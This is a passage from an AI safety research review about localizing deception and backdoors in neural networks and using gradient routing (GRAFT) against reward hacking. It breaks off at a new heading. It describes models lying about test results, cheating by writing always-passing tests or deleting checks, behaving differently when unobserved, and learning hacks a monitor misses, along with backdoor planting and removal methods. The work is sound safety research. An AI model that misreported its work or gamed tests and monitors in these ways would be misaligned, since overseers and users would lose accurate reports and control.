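The coding agent's false "all tests pass" uses the same words as a true one, so for absorption to work, the region would have to respond to the mismatch between the sentence and the log. The agent may well represent that mismatch, since probes can find signals of falsehood in many models. But the region might learn an easier cue from the labelled lies. If most of them came from sessions with one testing tool, the region could learn to respond to the tool. It would then be active during honest reports that mention the tool and inactive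 when the agent lies about something else.

Overseers would also need examples of honesty that they could trust. The remedy for co-adaptation switches the region off for data that a team confidently labels as ordinary. A lie hidden in that data would train only the rest of the network, with no chance of absorption. Shilov and colleagues avoided this problem in their Spanish experiments by putting every Spanish story without a label in the unlabelled class, so the ordinary class contained only English. A team working on deception couldn't be as sure that its honest class contained no lies. It could restrict that class to short tasks whose reports a program can check, but the agent might then learn to do without the region only on short tasks.

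Even low leakage could be too much. If training contains 10,000 unlabelled lies and leakage is 1%, the rest of the network learns as much about lying as an ordinary model would from 100 lies. That might be enough to teach it to lie, because a model that already understands its readers has little left to learn. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so the number of leaked lies may matter more than the percentage.

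Missing knowledge is also less of an advantage when someone supplies it in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is. A coding agent is always in this position, because the log, the disabled tests and the user's request are all in its context, and it can lie about them without having to remember anything.

Another gap is that, apart from the toy gridworld, these methods route text while a model first learns to predict language. An agent's habit of overselling its work probably develops later, when developers train it on tasks and reward it for results. Roland and colleagues don't know whether such training would strengthen the separation or weaken it. Ward and colleagues' work on reward hacking is closer to this later stage, but a reward hack usually leaves evidence in the code, which makes it easier to label than a lie.

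A useful next experiment would label one kind of lie and leave another unlabelled. Researchers could route an agent's lies about disabled tests to one region, leave its lies about unopened files unlabelled, and delete the region after training. If the agent then became honest about the files as well, and still wrote clear reports, absorption would have extended to deception that nobody had labelled. If it became honest only about the tests, the region would have captured lies on that topic rather than deception in general.

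## Where backdoors settle, and whether they can be gathered in one place

A backdoor is easier to study than deception because whoever planted it knows what triggers it and what it does. After trying to remove one, researchers can enter the trigger and see whether the behaviour still appears. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour. Backdoors are therefore a fairly direct test of whether an unwanted behaviour settles in a few units, and whether a developer can influence which ones.

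### Idle neurons

Early results were encouraging. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced three backdoors in networks that recognized faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The face network, for example, identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. Earlier work had suggested that backdoors occupy neurons that ordinary inputs don't activate, so the researchers ran clean inputs through each network and removed the neurons in one late layer one by one, starting with those that had the lowest average activation.

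The first neurons the researchers removed responded to neither clean inputs nor inputs with the trigger. The next group responded only to the trigger, so removing it weakened the backdoor and barely affected accuracy on clean inputs. Removing more neurons after that began to lower this accuracy. When the researchers stopped at a 4% loss of accuracy, attack success had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Attack success fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, so these networks had many spare neurons that a backdoor could use.

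Liu and colleagues also showed that attackers can adapt to pruning. They recommend pruning and then fine-tuning on clean data, which worked better than either step alone.

I doubt pruning idle neurons would do much to stop a coding agent from lying, because the neurons that help it mislead a user are probably active in honest work too.

### Setting a trap

Later defences try to control where the backdoor forms. In *Trap and Replace*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) divided an image classifier into a large stem and a small head that makes the final decision. They trained both on data in which 10% of the images carried a trigger and a false label, while also training the stem to preserve enough information for a second head to reconstruct the original image. This keeps the stem's output tied to the image's real content, so the shortcut from trigger to false label forms in the small head instead.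 They then replaced the small head with a new one trained on a small set of clean images.

Across ten attacks on a standard set of small photographs, average attack success fell from about 98% to 4.75%. Accuracy on clean images also fell substantially, from 88.5% to 82.9%.

In a control experiment that left out the redrawing task but still replaced the head, one attack kept a success rate of 99.99%, compared with 0.72% for the full method. So the redrawing task, not ordinary training, had moved that backdoor into the head. The size of the head also mattered. With a one-layer head, the same attack again succeeded 99.99% of the time. Three layers cut this to 0.74% and five to 0.37%, but with five layers accuracy on clean images fell to 73.5%, because the clean set was too small to retrain such a large head. A designated region for deception could also be too small to hold the behaviour, or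 so large that replacing it badly damages the model.

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, applied a similar idea to small language models that classify text. They first froze a model and trained simple classifiers on the activations from different layers. In the lowest layers, these classifiers quickly learned to recognize examples with a trigger but learned little about the real task. This makes sense, since spotting an odd word takes much less processing than judging whether a film review is favourable.

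They therefore attached a small "honeypot" classifier to the first layer. Its training loss gives more weight to examples it already finds easy. If it assigns a probability *p* to the label in the data, the usual gradient is multiplied by √*p*, so an example at 0.81 counts for 0.9 and one at 0.25 for only 0.5. The main network then ignores whatever the honeypot has learned too easily. For each example, the method computes

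*W* = honeypot's loss ÷ main network's recent average loss,

and the main network skips the example if *W* is below 0.1. Suppose the main network's average loss is 0.5. A triggered review on which the honeypot has a loss of 0.02 gives *W* = 0.04, and the main network never learns from it. A clean review with a honeypot loss of 0.6 gives 1.2, and training proceeds as normal.

Without the defence, all four kinds of trigger tested on film reviews worked every time. With it, the attack success rate fell to 6.6% for a single odd word and 7.7% for an inserted sentence, but only to 20.9% for text in a biblical style and 22.9% for an unusual sentence structure. Accuracy dropped by about a percentage point on average.

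Unlike absorption, neither trap needs any poisoned examples to be labeled. But both depend on the backdoor being easier to learn than the task, and the honeypot worked less well when triggers were less superficial or when it was attached to higher layers. A coding agent's false "all tests pass" isn't oddly worded, and Boxo and colleagues' probes did no better than chance in early layers. A honeypot attached to the agent's early layers would therefore probably have nothing to detect.

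### Planting backdoors to catch others

Both traps have to be in place before the network learns the backdoor. Locphylax, a method from Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, starts with a model that may already have one. The defender doesn't know the trigger or what it does, and proceeds as follows:

1. Plant two known backdoors. The defender fine-tunes the model so that two chosen phrases, such as "Make life better", produce a fixed and harmless reply, "What can I say". Clean examples in the same training keep ordinary answers unchanged.
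2. Pull them together. During the same training, a penalty acts on the model's final-layer activations. If *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the average activations for the two phrases, an example *h* containing either phrase adds roughly ‖*h* − *μ*₁‖² + ‖*h* − *μ*₂‖² to the loss. The penalty is smallest when all the triggered examples sit at one point.
3. Retrain the shared response. The defender fine-tunes the model again, now pairing the planted phrases with correct answers.

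The hidden backdoor seems to disappear along with the planted ones. One model judged the sentiment of film reviews and began its answer with "Aha" whenever the input contained "Current year 2024". After the planting, that trigger produced "What can I say" instead, and after the retraining it produced an ordinary answer.

The table gives attack success in per cent, averaged over word, phrase and long-passage triggers. Distillation trains the model to copy the attention patterns of a version fine-tuned on clean data. PDB plants a defensive backdoor to suppress the hidden one, and Fine-Mixing blends the model's weights with those of a clean model.

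| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.3 | 96.6 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 73.8 |
| Distillation | 60.1 | 55.3 | 89.3 | 68.2 |
| PDB | 39.9 | 18.1 | 39.0 | 32.3 |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7 | 27.5 | 9.4 | 18.5 |
| Locphylax | 5.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 4.41 |

Locphylax has the best average on every model and reduces accuracy very little. But its lead over Fine-Mixing is about 14 points, well short of the 28 to 69 points in the paper's abstract. A trigger based on sentence structure still worked 23% of the time, much as it did against the honeypot.

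### Gathered or overwritten?

Lin and colleagues describe the gathering as a discovery about how backdoors behave, and some of their evidence supports this. The penalty in the second step applies only to the planted phrases, yet the unknown trigger ends up near them in the final layer. They report that this also happens without the penalty, though less completely. So the model must process the unknown trigger and the planted ones similarly in some respect.

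But their own explanation is that the new training overwrites the old answer. Once different triggers lead to the same reply, their final-layer activations should be similar, because those activations largely determine the next word. In the middle layers, where the model is still computing its response, the triggers produced quite different activations.

Experiments on single attention heads suggest the same thing. In the layers that mattered most for the backdoor, the researchers made one head at a time spread its attention evenly, so that it could no longer pick out particular words, and measured how far attack success fell. Before they planted further backdoors, disabling one head reduced the original trigger's success by 40.19% on average, compared with 93.59% afterwards. But the most important layer had also moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the planted backdoors were.

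The move is clearer in a second model, which acquired its backdoor through training on human preferences. The table gives the average drop in attack success after disabling a single head in each layer.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 97% | 97% | 28% | 22% | 19% |
| After planting | 22% | 20% | 93% | 85% | 96% |

This backdoor was fragile from the start, since disabling one head in layer 5 or layer 11 nearly eliminated it. The planting made it depend on three other layers instead of those two, probably by giving the old trigger a new route to a new answer. This didn't concentrate the backdoor any further.

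I think Locphylax mostly causes the backdoors to gather, helped somewhat by a similarity the model already represents. A useful control would be an odd phrase that had never been a trigger. If that phrase also moved towards the planted triggers, the model would be grouping strange inputs in general rather than backdoors.

This hardly matters to someone who only wants the backdoor gone, but it matters a good deal to an auditor, because where a behaviour sits after the planting reveals little about where it was before. Suppose a team taught the coding agent two artificial lies, pulled them together and retrained the shared response. The agent might become more honest, but the team wouldn't have learned where its original lies came from. The team also couldn't check the result by entering the hidden trigger, as Lin and colleagues did.

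### Triggers that borrow ordinary machinery

If a backdoor uses units of its own, deleting them does little harm to the model's other abilities. Recent work on Gaperon, a family of English–French language models, found a backdoor without units of its own. Gaperon's developers deliberately included harmless triggers in its training data. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

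Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, searched models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters for the attention heads involved. They gave a model an English passage with a fake Latin phrase, then replaced each head's activation with its average from passages containing the real trigger. They classed the heads that most increased the probability of a French or German continuation as trigger heads. To find the ordinary language heads, they compared trigger-free passages in the target language and in English.

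The top ten heads from each search were compared using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French lists shared five heads, for an index of 5/15, or 0.33, and the German lists shared six, for 6/14, or 0.43. Across all three model sizes, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, while chance would give less than 0.01. Many of the same language heads were also used for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so those heads aren't a by-product of the backdoor.

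Text classifiers show a hint of the same thing. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found attention heads that normally attend to meaningful words or separators but switch to the trigger word when it is present.

Reuse makes ablation a much less attractive way to remove a backdoor. When Lasnier and colleagues ablated the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text. Ablation hardly affected French in the two larger models in either case. The researchers suggest that extensive training on French had given these models other ways to produce it. A developer who deleted the shared heads would therefore damage ordinary German along with the German backdoor, and might not stop the French one.

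The overlap is only partial, however, and the trigger's signal is also confined to one position in the text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the French trigger and finds that its whole effect passes through the last token of the Latin phrase. Corrupting that token in the final layers stopped the switch to French, while corrupting any of the other eight trigger tokens made little difference. In the middle layers, the signal runs in directions that ordinary language probes miss, so a probe for the wrong feature can miss a behaviour even when it is concentrated in one place.

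Corrupting everything at that position can also damage normal abilities. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried to be more precise by using sparse autoencoders to find features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary requests to translate into French or German or on samples of training text. They scored each feature with F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature with the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

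At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention outputs, the neuron blocks and the residual stream all contained near-perfect detectors, but only those in the residual stream gave much control. In the best French run, ablating the selected residual-stream features cut the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%. In one attention run, a feature had an F1 of 1.0, but the ablation had no effect. At the last layer, the features mostly reflected the language the model was already set to produce, and ablating them did not lower the French rate (71% before, 77% after).

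As in the deception research, researchers could detect the behaviour but not reliably control it, though here they knew what caused it. This makes it more likely that the similar failures in deception research come from how networks work rather than from bad labels.

Antoun and colleagues also imitated an auditor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger, by training the autoencoders on text without the trigger. Some features could still switch the model into French or German. At layer 26, ablation reduced French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%, a much weaker effect than the best results with trigger text. The researchers conclude that tracing the route from the trigger to the behaviour still requires comparisons with triggered text. An overseer looking for unknown lies is in roughly the same position as this auditor.

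The sunglasses backdoor used idle neurons, while the Latin phrase used heads that already had a function. The networks are very different, so there may be several reasons for this. One is probably that Gaperon could already write French, so the trigger only had to activate that ability, whereas the face network had no existing link between sunglasses and one particular person. If this is right, deception in a language model should also reuse existing components, because the model has already learned from human writing how people mislead each other. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse circuits in the same way.

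Reuse leaves localization possible but suggests a different target, the part of the computation that controls when the model uses the shared ability. With the Latin phrase, that part passes through a single token. Nobody has shown that a decision to lie has a comparable bottleneck.

### Detection as a game

All these results concern particular backdoors and defences. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when defence is possible at all. They define a game over a class of functions that output 0 or 1.

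The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from the class. Chance then picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution. The attacker replaces *f* with another function *f*\* from the same class, which has to satisfy

P(*f*\*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε* and *f*\*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*\*).

The backdoored function must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but it can differ on at most a fraction *ε* of all inputs. The defender receives, with equal probability, either the original function and a random input or the backdoored function and the trigger, and has to tell which. The defender can examine the whole function, and wins automatically if the backdoored function breaks the rules.

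The trigger must be random because attackers could sometimes make the two cases look exactly alike if they could choose the original function after seeing the trigger.

The main result depends on the VC dimension *d* of the class, a standard measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. A defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of at most

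max(½, 1 − Θ(*dε*)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor".

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every function in the class answers 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. This class has a VC dimension of 1. Let the original threshold be 0.5 and *ε* be 0.01. To change the answer at a trigger of 0.8, the attacker would have to move the threshold past 0.8, which changes 30% of all answers. The attacker can only use triggers within 0.01 of the threshold, and a randomly chosen trigger falls in that range 2% of the time. The defender can therefore accept every function and win 99% of games.

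Another class can give any pattern of answers on 100 equally likely inputs, again with an *ε* of 0.01. The attacker can change just one answer. If the original pattern was random, the backdoored one looks just as random, so the defender can only guess.

A backdoor is detectable when the class of functions is rigid enough that changing one answer forces other answers to change or makes the function look strange. The defender in the proof learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers, then uses it to predict the answer on the given input. The defender repeats this many times, and if most predictions disagree with the suspect function, the input is probably a trigger.

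That defence takes exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever the class can be learned quickly, and that some classes allow fast defence but not fast learning. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are provably undetectable by any defender with realistic computing power.

Large neural networks are very flexible, so the theorem gives little direct assurance about them. It is more useful because it leads to a distinction between defences that relearn the function and defences that examine how the function computes an answer. Christiano and colleagues call the second kind mechanistic and give an example with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When all inputs are equally likely, a defender only has to count the questions on the path to the answer. A backdoor that affects very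 few inputs needs an unusually long path, and ordinary inputs rarely follow such a path in a tree of moderate size.

Localization is an attempt to make mechanistic defences possible for networks. A designated region that is active when the network lies and inactive otherwise would serve the same purpose as the tree's long path. But the long path follows from the rules of the game, and nothing comparable forces a network to use the region when it lies.

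### From planted triggers to learned lies

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates only while it detects signs of training, and they explain where the analogy fails. In the game, the attacker has to make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender's relearning method may depend on that requirement. When a model becomes deceptive without an attacker, its behaviour comes from the network's design and the training data, so relearning the function by a similar process might reproduce the deception. They therefore think mechanistic defences look more promising, although they give few examples.

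The trigger is also different. A Latin phrase has a fixed wording and a last token, but a deceptive agent might respond to many different signs that nobody will open the log, including facts it has inferred rather than read. The defences already did worse when the trigger was a style or a sentence structure, and an inferred fact is even less like a single odd word.

Planted backdoors usually have little to do with a model's main task, which probably makes them easier to separate from it. The word "Aha", for example, doesn't help a model judge a film review. But if users reward the coding agent for reporting success, its tendency to misreport develops along with its ability to write reports that users like, and the two may share most of their units. Its lies also vary with the situation and the reader, so there may be no single response for a defender to overwrite.

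Most of these defences also rely on clean data. Wang and colleagues needed a few thousand trusted images, and Lin and colleagues needed ordinary examples with correct answers. It is harder to confirm that a report is honest, for the same reasons that it is hard to label lies.

Learned deception might be an easier problem than a planted backdoor, for two reasons. First, nobody has designed it to defeat a particular defence. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the cryptographic constructions, although a trained network could still be hard to read in a looser sense. Second, unlike someone who downloads a suspect model, the developer has the training data and can save copies of the model during training. They could use these to look for when the coding agent's false reports first appeared and what training was rewarding at the time.

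## Whether the training signal teaches a model to hide

Attackers plant backdoors deliberately, but an agent's habit of lying would more likely develop because training rewarded it. A developer with an imperfect monitor can penalize the reports it flags, but this risks rewarding lies that are harder to detect. The developer can instead send those reports for review without changing their scores.

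Researchers have compared these uses of a monitor directly, though only with toy goals and reward hacks.

### An agent that can tell when it is unobserved

Cloud and colleagues built a simple version of the problem in 2024. A small agent walks around a grid of 25 squares, one of which holds a diamond and another a ghost. Reaching either one ends the episode. The researchers wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but each of the two squares was under oversight only some of the time. If the agent reached one without oversight, its score couldn't depend on whether it had found the diamond or the ghost. The agent's input included which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave differently when unobserved.

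One agent, trained with penalties, received −1 for reaching the ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching either square in any other case. It learned to do almost exactly what these scores reward, avoiding the ghost under oversight but going to an unobserved ghost whenever the ghost was nearer than the diamond. No other choice of scores would have solved the problem, because an unobserved ghost and an unobserved diamond must always receive the same score.

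The routed agent earned +1 for reaching either the ghost square or the diamond square. It had a module for each, and a gate that set how much each module contributed. When an episode ended at an observed ghost, only the ghost module learned from it, and training pushed the gate towards that module. Episodes that ended at an observed diamond did the same for the diamond module. Unobserved episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers fixed the gate so that only the diamond module contributed.

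The resulting agent headed for the diamond even when neither square was under oversight. With 1% oversight, it did better than both the agent with penalties and one that learned only from observed episodes. With 5%, it did about as well as those two agents did with 30%. The gate mattered as well as the routing. Without the gate, the modules specialized early in training but then, on average, became more alike again.

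The routed agent would still walk onto the ghost if the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Ablation had removed the goal of reaching ghosts, but nothing had taught the agent to avoid them. Similarly, a coding agent without its lying module might no longer try to mislead anyone, but still write "all tests pass" without checking because that was the quickest way to finish.

### How GRAFT divides the learning

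Ward and colleagues brought this idea to language models with a method called GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning. They start with a trained model, freeze its weights, and add two small groups of neurons to every layer. The *retain adapter* is for wanted behaviour, and the *forget adapter* is the designated region for unwanted behaviour. Each layer's neuron block then outputs

block(*x*) + *R*(*x*) + *F*(*x*),

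where *x* is the input and *R* and *F* are the two adapters. Both contribute nothing at the start of training. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the two adapters together were about 0.7% of the size of the original network.

The model then learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Each step of GRAFT works as follows:

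1. With both adapters on, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the monitor flags any that it recognizes as hacks.
2. Each attempt gets an advantage, a number that says how strongly to encourage or discourage it. The advantage is (*r* − *m*) / *s*, where *r* is the attempt's score, *m* is the average score of the unflagged attempts in its group, and *s* is the spread of all the scores in the group.
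3. An unflagged attempt updates both adapters. A flagged attempt updates only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. The model also attempts some *anchor* tasks with the forget adapter switched off, and these update only the retain adapter.

At the end, the researchers delete the forget adapter and keep the rest.

The monitor never changes *r*. The doubling in the third step is there to keep it from influencing the reward indirectly. Blocking one of two equal adapters roughly halves how much the model learns from a flagged attempt. Without the doubling, the model would pick up flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, much as if the flagged hacks had earned a lower score. (The optimizer needs a change too, because the usual one rescales updates in a way that would cancel the doubling.)

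Flagged attempts don't count towards *m* because hacks usually score well. If they raised the average, the attempts that update the retain adapter would mostly score below it, and the adapter would learn mainly what not to do. Without the anchor tasks, training would never directly improve the model in the form people will use.

### The word the monitor misses

One of the toy environments asks simple questions about household objects. The scoring has a deliberate flaw. On questions about colour, an answer earns an extra 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" that it contains. The monitor flags the last three words but misses "indeed".

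Suppose the model gives four answers to "What color is a banana?" The table compares GRAFT to a penalty of 10 for flagged answers, the size Ward and colleagues used in this environment. For GRAFT, *m* is 1.05, the average of the two unflagged scores, 1.0 and 1.1.

| Answer | Flagged | Score | Score with penalty | Score minus *m* (GRAFT) | What learns under GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.05 | Both adapters |
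| A banana is actually yellow. | Yes | 1.1 | −8.9 | +0.05 | Forget adapter, doubled |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | No | 1.1 | 1.1 | +0.05 | Both adapters |
| A banana is actually green. | Yes | 0.1 | −9.9 | −0.95 | Forget adapter, doubled |

Under the penalty, the model soon stops using "actually". It can then give either the plain answer or the one with "indeed", which always earns 0.1 more. In the experiment, training with penalties produced a model that consistently said "indeed".

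Under GRAFT, "actually" and "indeed" get the same reward, so training doesn't push the model to switch from one to the other. The retain adapter learns nothing from answers with "actually". But it does learn from "A banana is indeed yellow", which scores above the average, and on this arithmetic alone the model would still say "indeed" after ablation. Routing removes the incentive to move from detected hacks to undetected ones, but something else has to keep the undetected ones out of the retain adapter.

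Across six toy environments and a model with 135 million parameters, models trained with GRAFT hacked less after ablation than those trained with any other method tested, and they still improved on the intended tasks. Penalizing flagged attempts or filtering them out nearly eliminated detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing, because a fifth of the GRAFT models' attempts in these environments were anchor attempts at the same tasks, which carried a penalty for flagged hacks.

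### Cheating at arithmetic

The main experiment used a number game and Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. A typical problem is to reach 98 from 44, 19 and 35, using each number once. The model returns a solution and the code that tests it, and gets full marks if the solution passes that test. It can therefore cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the check that it used each number once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The monitor recognized only tests that always pass.

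Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of attempts. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that always passed, and did so most of the time. Penalties eliminated these tests, but the model learned to delete the check instead, on about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have found no cheating in this model.

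With GRAFT, the full model wrote always-passing tests on up to 38% of attempts. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, cheating of all kinds fell to 1.6%. In a version of the game where it couldn't cheat, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than at the start. In a control where both adapters learned from every attempt, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the researchers deleted one adapter, so most of the benefit came from the routing.

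GRAFT's lead over inoculation prompting, a much simpler method, disappeared when only half of the problems allowed cheating. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that encourages or permits the cheating, then removes the instruction afterwards.

The researchers also tested whether the forget adapter had learned more than one kind of cheating. They gave the model programming problems in a similar format, where it could cheat by writing the expected answers straight into its code, which isn't possible in the number game. With the forget adapter on, the model cheated on 39.6% of these problems, compared with 11.5% before training. With the adapter off, it cheated on 9.9%. So the adapter, whose training labels covered one kind of cheating, also made another kind more likely. But in four of five versions with less familiar prompts, the full model cheated at close to its original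 rate.

### Imitating agents that cheat

Ward and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, without rewards, by having it imitate records of stronger models carrying out multi-step programming tasks. Half of the records contained reward hacks. The researchers labelled a random fifth of the hacks and routed them to the forget adapter. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without an instruction to pass by exploiting flaws in the checks.

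| Model | Hack rate with the prompt | Hack rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 30% | under about 5% |
| Trained only on honest records | about 30% | under about 5% |
| Both adapters learn from everything, one deleted | about 80% | under about 5% |
| GRAFT | 0% | under about 5% |

With the prompt, GRAFT clearly did best, and it solved as many tasks honestly as the model that had seen only honest records. The researchers point out that developers may not want a model to ignore an instruction like this, but the result shows a large change in the model's tendency to hack. Without the prompt, the methods differed little, and the control without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did.

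The numbers are also imprecise, because each method had a single training run. Zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The model was trained to copy a fixed set of records, with no score that could reward hiding. The experiment therefore tests whether hacking can be localized, but not whether routing avoids teaching evasion.

GRAFT hacked less under the prompt than the original model, so deleting the forget adapter must have done more than undo what the model learned from the hack records. The forget adapter may have made hacking too likely during training, and the retain adapter may have learned to counteract it. That effect would remain after the deletion. Ward and colleagues didn't test this.

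### Why undetected hacks might disappear

The researchers offer three explanations for what the banana arithmetic leaves open:

- **Preempted exploration.** If flagged hacks already earn full marks, the model gains little from finding other kinds, so undetected hacks seldom appear in training.
- **Inoculation.** Once the forget adapter makes hacking likely in general, an undetected hack is an output the model already expects. Training changes the weights less for such outputs, so the retain adapter learns less from them.
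- **Absorption.** An undetected hack strengthens the hacking features already in the forget adapter, and a smaller share of the update goes to the retain adapter.

Preempted exploration fits the number game, where undetected kinds of cheating never became more common during training. It can't explain the experiment with Qwen3-32B, where the records were fixed in advance, or the toy environments in which the model produced undetectable hacks throughout.

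There is little evidence for the other two, and gradient measurements gave little support for absorption. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, GRAFT did better than a method that trains a forget adapter and then freezes it, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter doesn't fully explain GRAFT's results.

Preempted exploration is probably the explanation least likely to carry over to lying. It requires detected hacks to score as high as undetected ones. GRAFT keeps the monitor's judgments out of the score, but a coding agent's score may also depend on its users, who rate it badly when they catch it lying. Users are likely to catch much the same lies as a monitor. Subtle lies would then score higher than obvious ones even with perfect routing, and the agent would have an incentive to look for them.

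It also offers little protection later. A model may never have tried the undetected hacks because the detected ones earned enough reward. Once deleting the forget adapter removes the detected hacks, further training on the same flawed scores might lead the model to discover the undetected ones.

### Where GRAFT fails

GRAFT failed most directly when Ward and colleagues swapped which hacks the monitor could detect. In an environment about adding numbers, the monitor normally caught the word "indeed" and missed the other three hack words. After the swap, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. The swap made little difference in two other environments, which the researchers think is because the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks.

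The share of hacks that are detectable at the start of training can't fully explain whether GRAFT works. In the addition environment, the swap left about a fifth of the model's initial hacks detectable. The initial share was about the same for the object questions, where GRAFT worked. Nobody can yet predict when learning from flagged hacks will carry over to unflagged ones.

GRAFT can also leave the model with no good behavior to learn from. In one environment the task is to sort a list, but the model also earns points for copying the list unsorted. Normally, half of the prompts make clear that copying won't earn points. When the researchers removed that cue, the model copied on every prompt and never practised sorting. A penalty did slightly better because it made sorting worth trying. GRAFT couldn't create that incentive because it never changes the score.

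More often, the model does worse on the intended task, because some useful skills develop in the forget adapter and are lost when it is removed. Anchor tasks help, but cheating must give no advantage on them, and such tasks may be hard to find. Without anchors, performance barely changed in the number game but fell to nearly zero in two of the toy environments. When the monitor randomly missed more of the detectable hacks, catching as few as one in ten, models trained with GRAFT still hacked less than those trained with the penalty method but often did worse on the task.

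The experiments leave out much of what a developer would face. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules, but a real one would probably be another language model. Each of those experiments involved a single reply rather than a long session. The researchers also chose environments where penalties lead to undetected hacking, so they can't say how often that happens. They suggest that developers with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

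### Routing without labels

A monitor doesn't help against a hack that nobody has thought of, so a way to route without one would be valuable. In a 2026 experiment that Ward and colleagues cite, a researcher with a single graphics processor tried to replace the labels with a "hacking direction", the average difference between a model's activations on about 20 cheating solutions and on matching honest ones. During training, the researcher routed attempts that lined up with this direction to an adapter that would later be deleted.

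None of the label-free directions was accurate enough to use for routing once a flaw in the experiment was fixed. To save time, the researcher had inserted ready-made hacks into the early training, while the honest attempts came from the model itself. Almost any meaningful direction could tell these two sources apart. The label-free directions therefore worked almost perfectly at first, but so did a direction made from text about vampires and werewolves.

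The researcher then used the example pairs only to set the adapters' starting weights, so that one would learn hacks faster and the other would learn honest solutions faster. After training, deleting the first adapter cut hacking from 53% to 19.5%. But a control with the two directions reversed reached 22%, and the test had only 32 problems, so the starting direction may have contributed little.

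The type of adapter may also have limited the method, which used LoRA adapters, a common kind whose changes add up to a single change in the same weights. When Ward and colleagues tried LoRA in GRAFT, it separated behaviours less well than added neurons did.

### When a penalty is enough

Penalties don't always teach evasion. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark project that Nanda and Josh Engels advised, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with a loophole that let the model's code overwrite the function that tested it. The model exploited the loophole or tried to 0.09% of the time before training, and exploited it 79% of the time after ordinary training.

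The hacking rate stayed at about 0% when the penalty was based on a perfect monitor, and also when it was based on a linear probe that classified only 80% of attempts correctly during training. With a monitor whose simulated accuracy was 90%, the rate averaged 15% because the model learned to hack in one of the three runs.

That run probably failed because the penalty was too small. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, the penalty for being flagged by the monitor is also 1, and the monitor is wrong at random 10% of the time. A hack then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on average. A correct honest answer earns 0.9, but an incorrect one earns −0.1. On problems the model can't solve, hacking therefore earns more than failing honestly. Raising the penalty to 2 fixes this, since a hack then earns −0.8 and an honest failure −0.2.

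If the monitor always misses one kind of hack, that hack earns the full point however large the penalty is. The main difference between the two sets of monitors is that the simulated ones in the benchmark made random errors, while the ones in the GRAFT experiments had gaps like this that a model could learn to use.

Real monitors make both sorts of error. The probe's success is encouraging for penalties because its mistakes weren't random, but the runs lasted only 200 steps and showed some signs of evasion. In runs where hacking became established, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the language-model monitor was less accurate on long answers. There were too few such runs to tell whether training had favoured evasion or the monitor had got worse.

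The benchmark also tested filtering, which removes flagged attempts from training. Even with a perfect monitor, the model kept trying to overwrite the test function, often while giving a correct answer. Those answers weren't hacks by the benchmark's definition, so they stayed in the training data and reinforced the behavior. Routing could have the same weakness, because an unflagged answer that contains unwanted behavior updates both adapters. The benchmark didn't test routing, so its results don't show which method would handle such answers better.

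### Training against a lie detector

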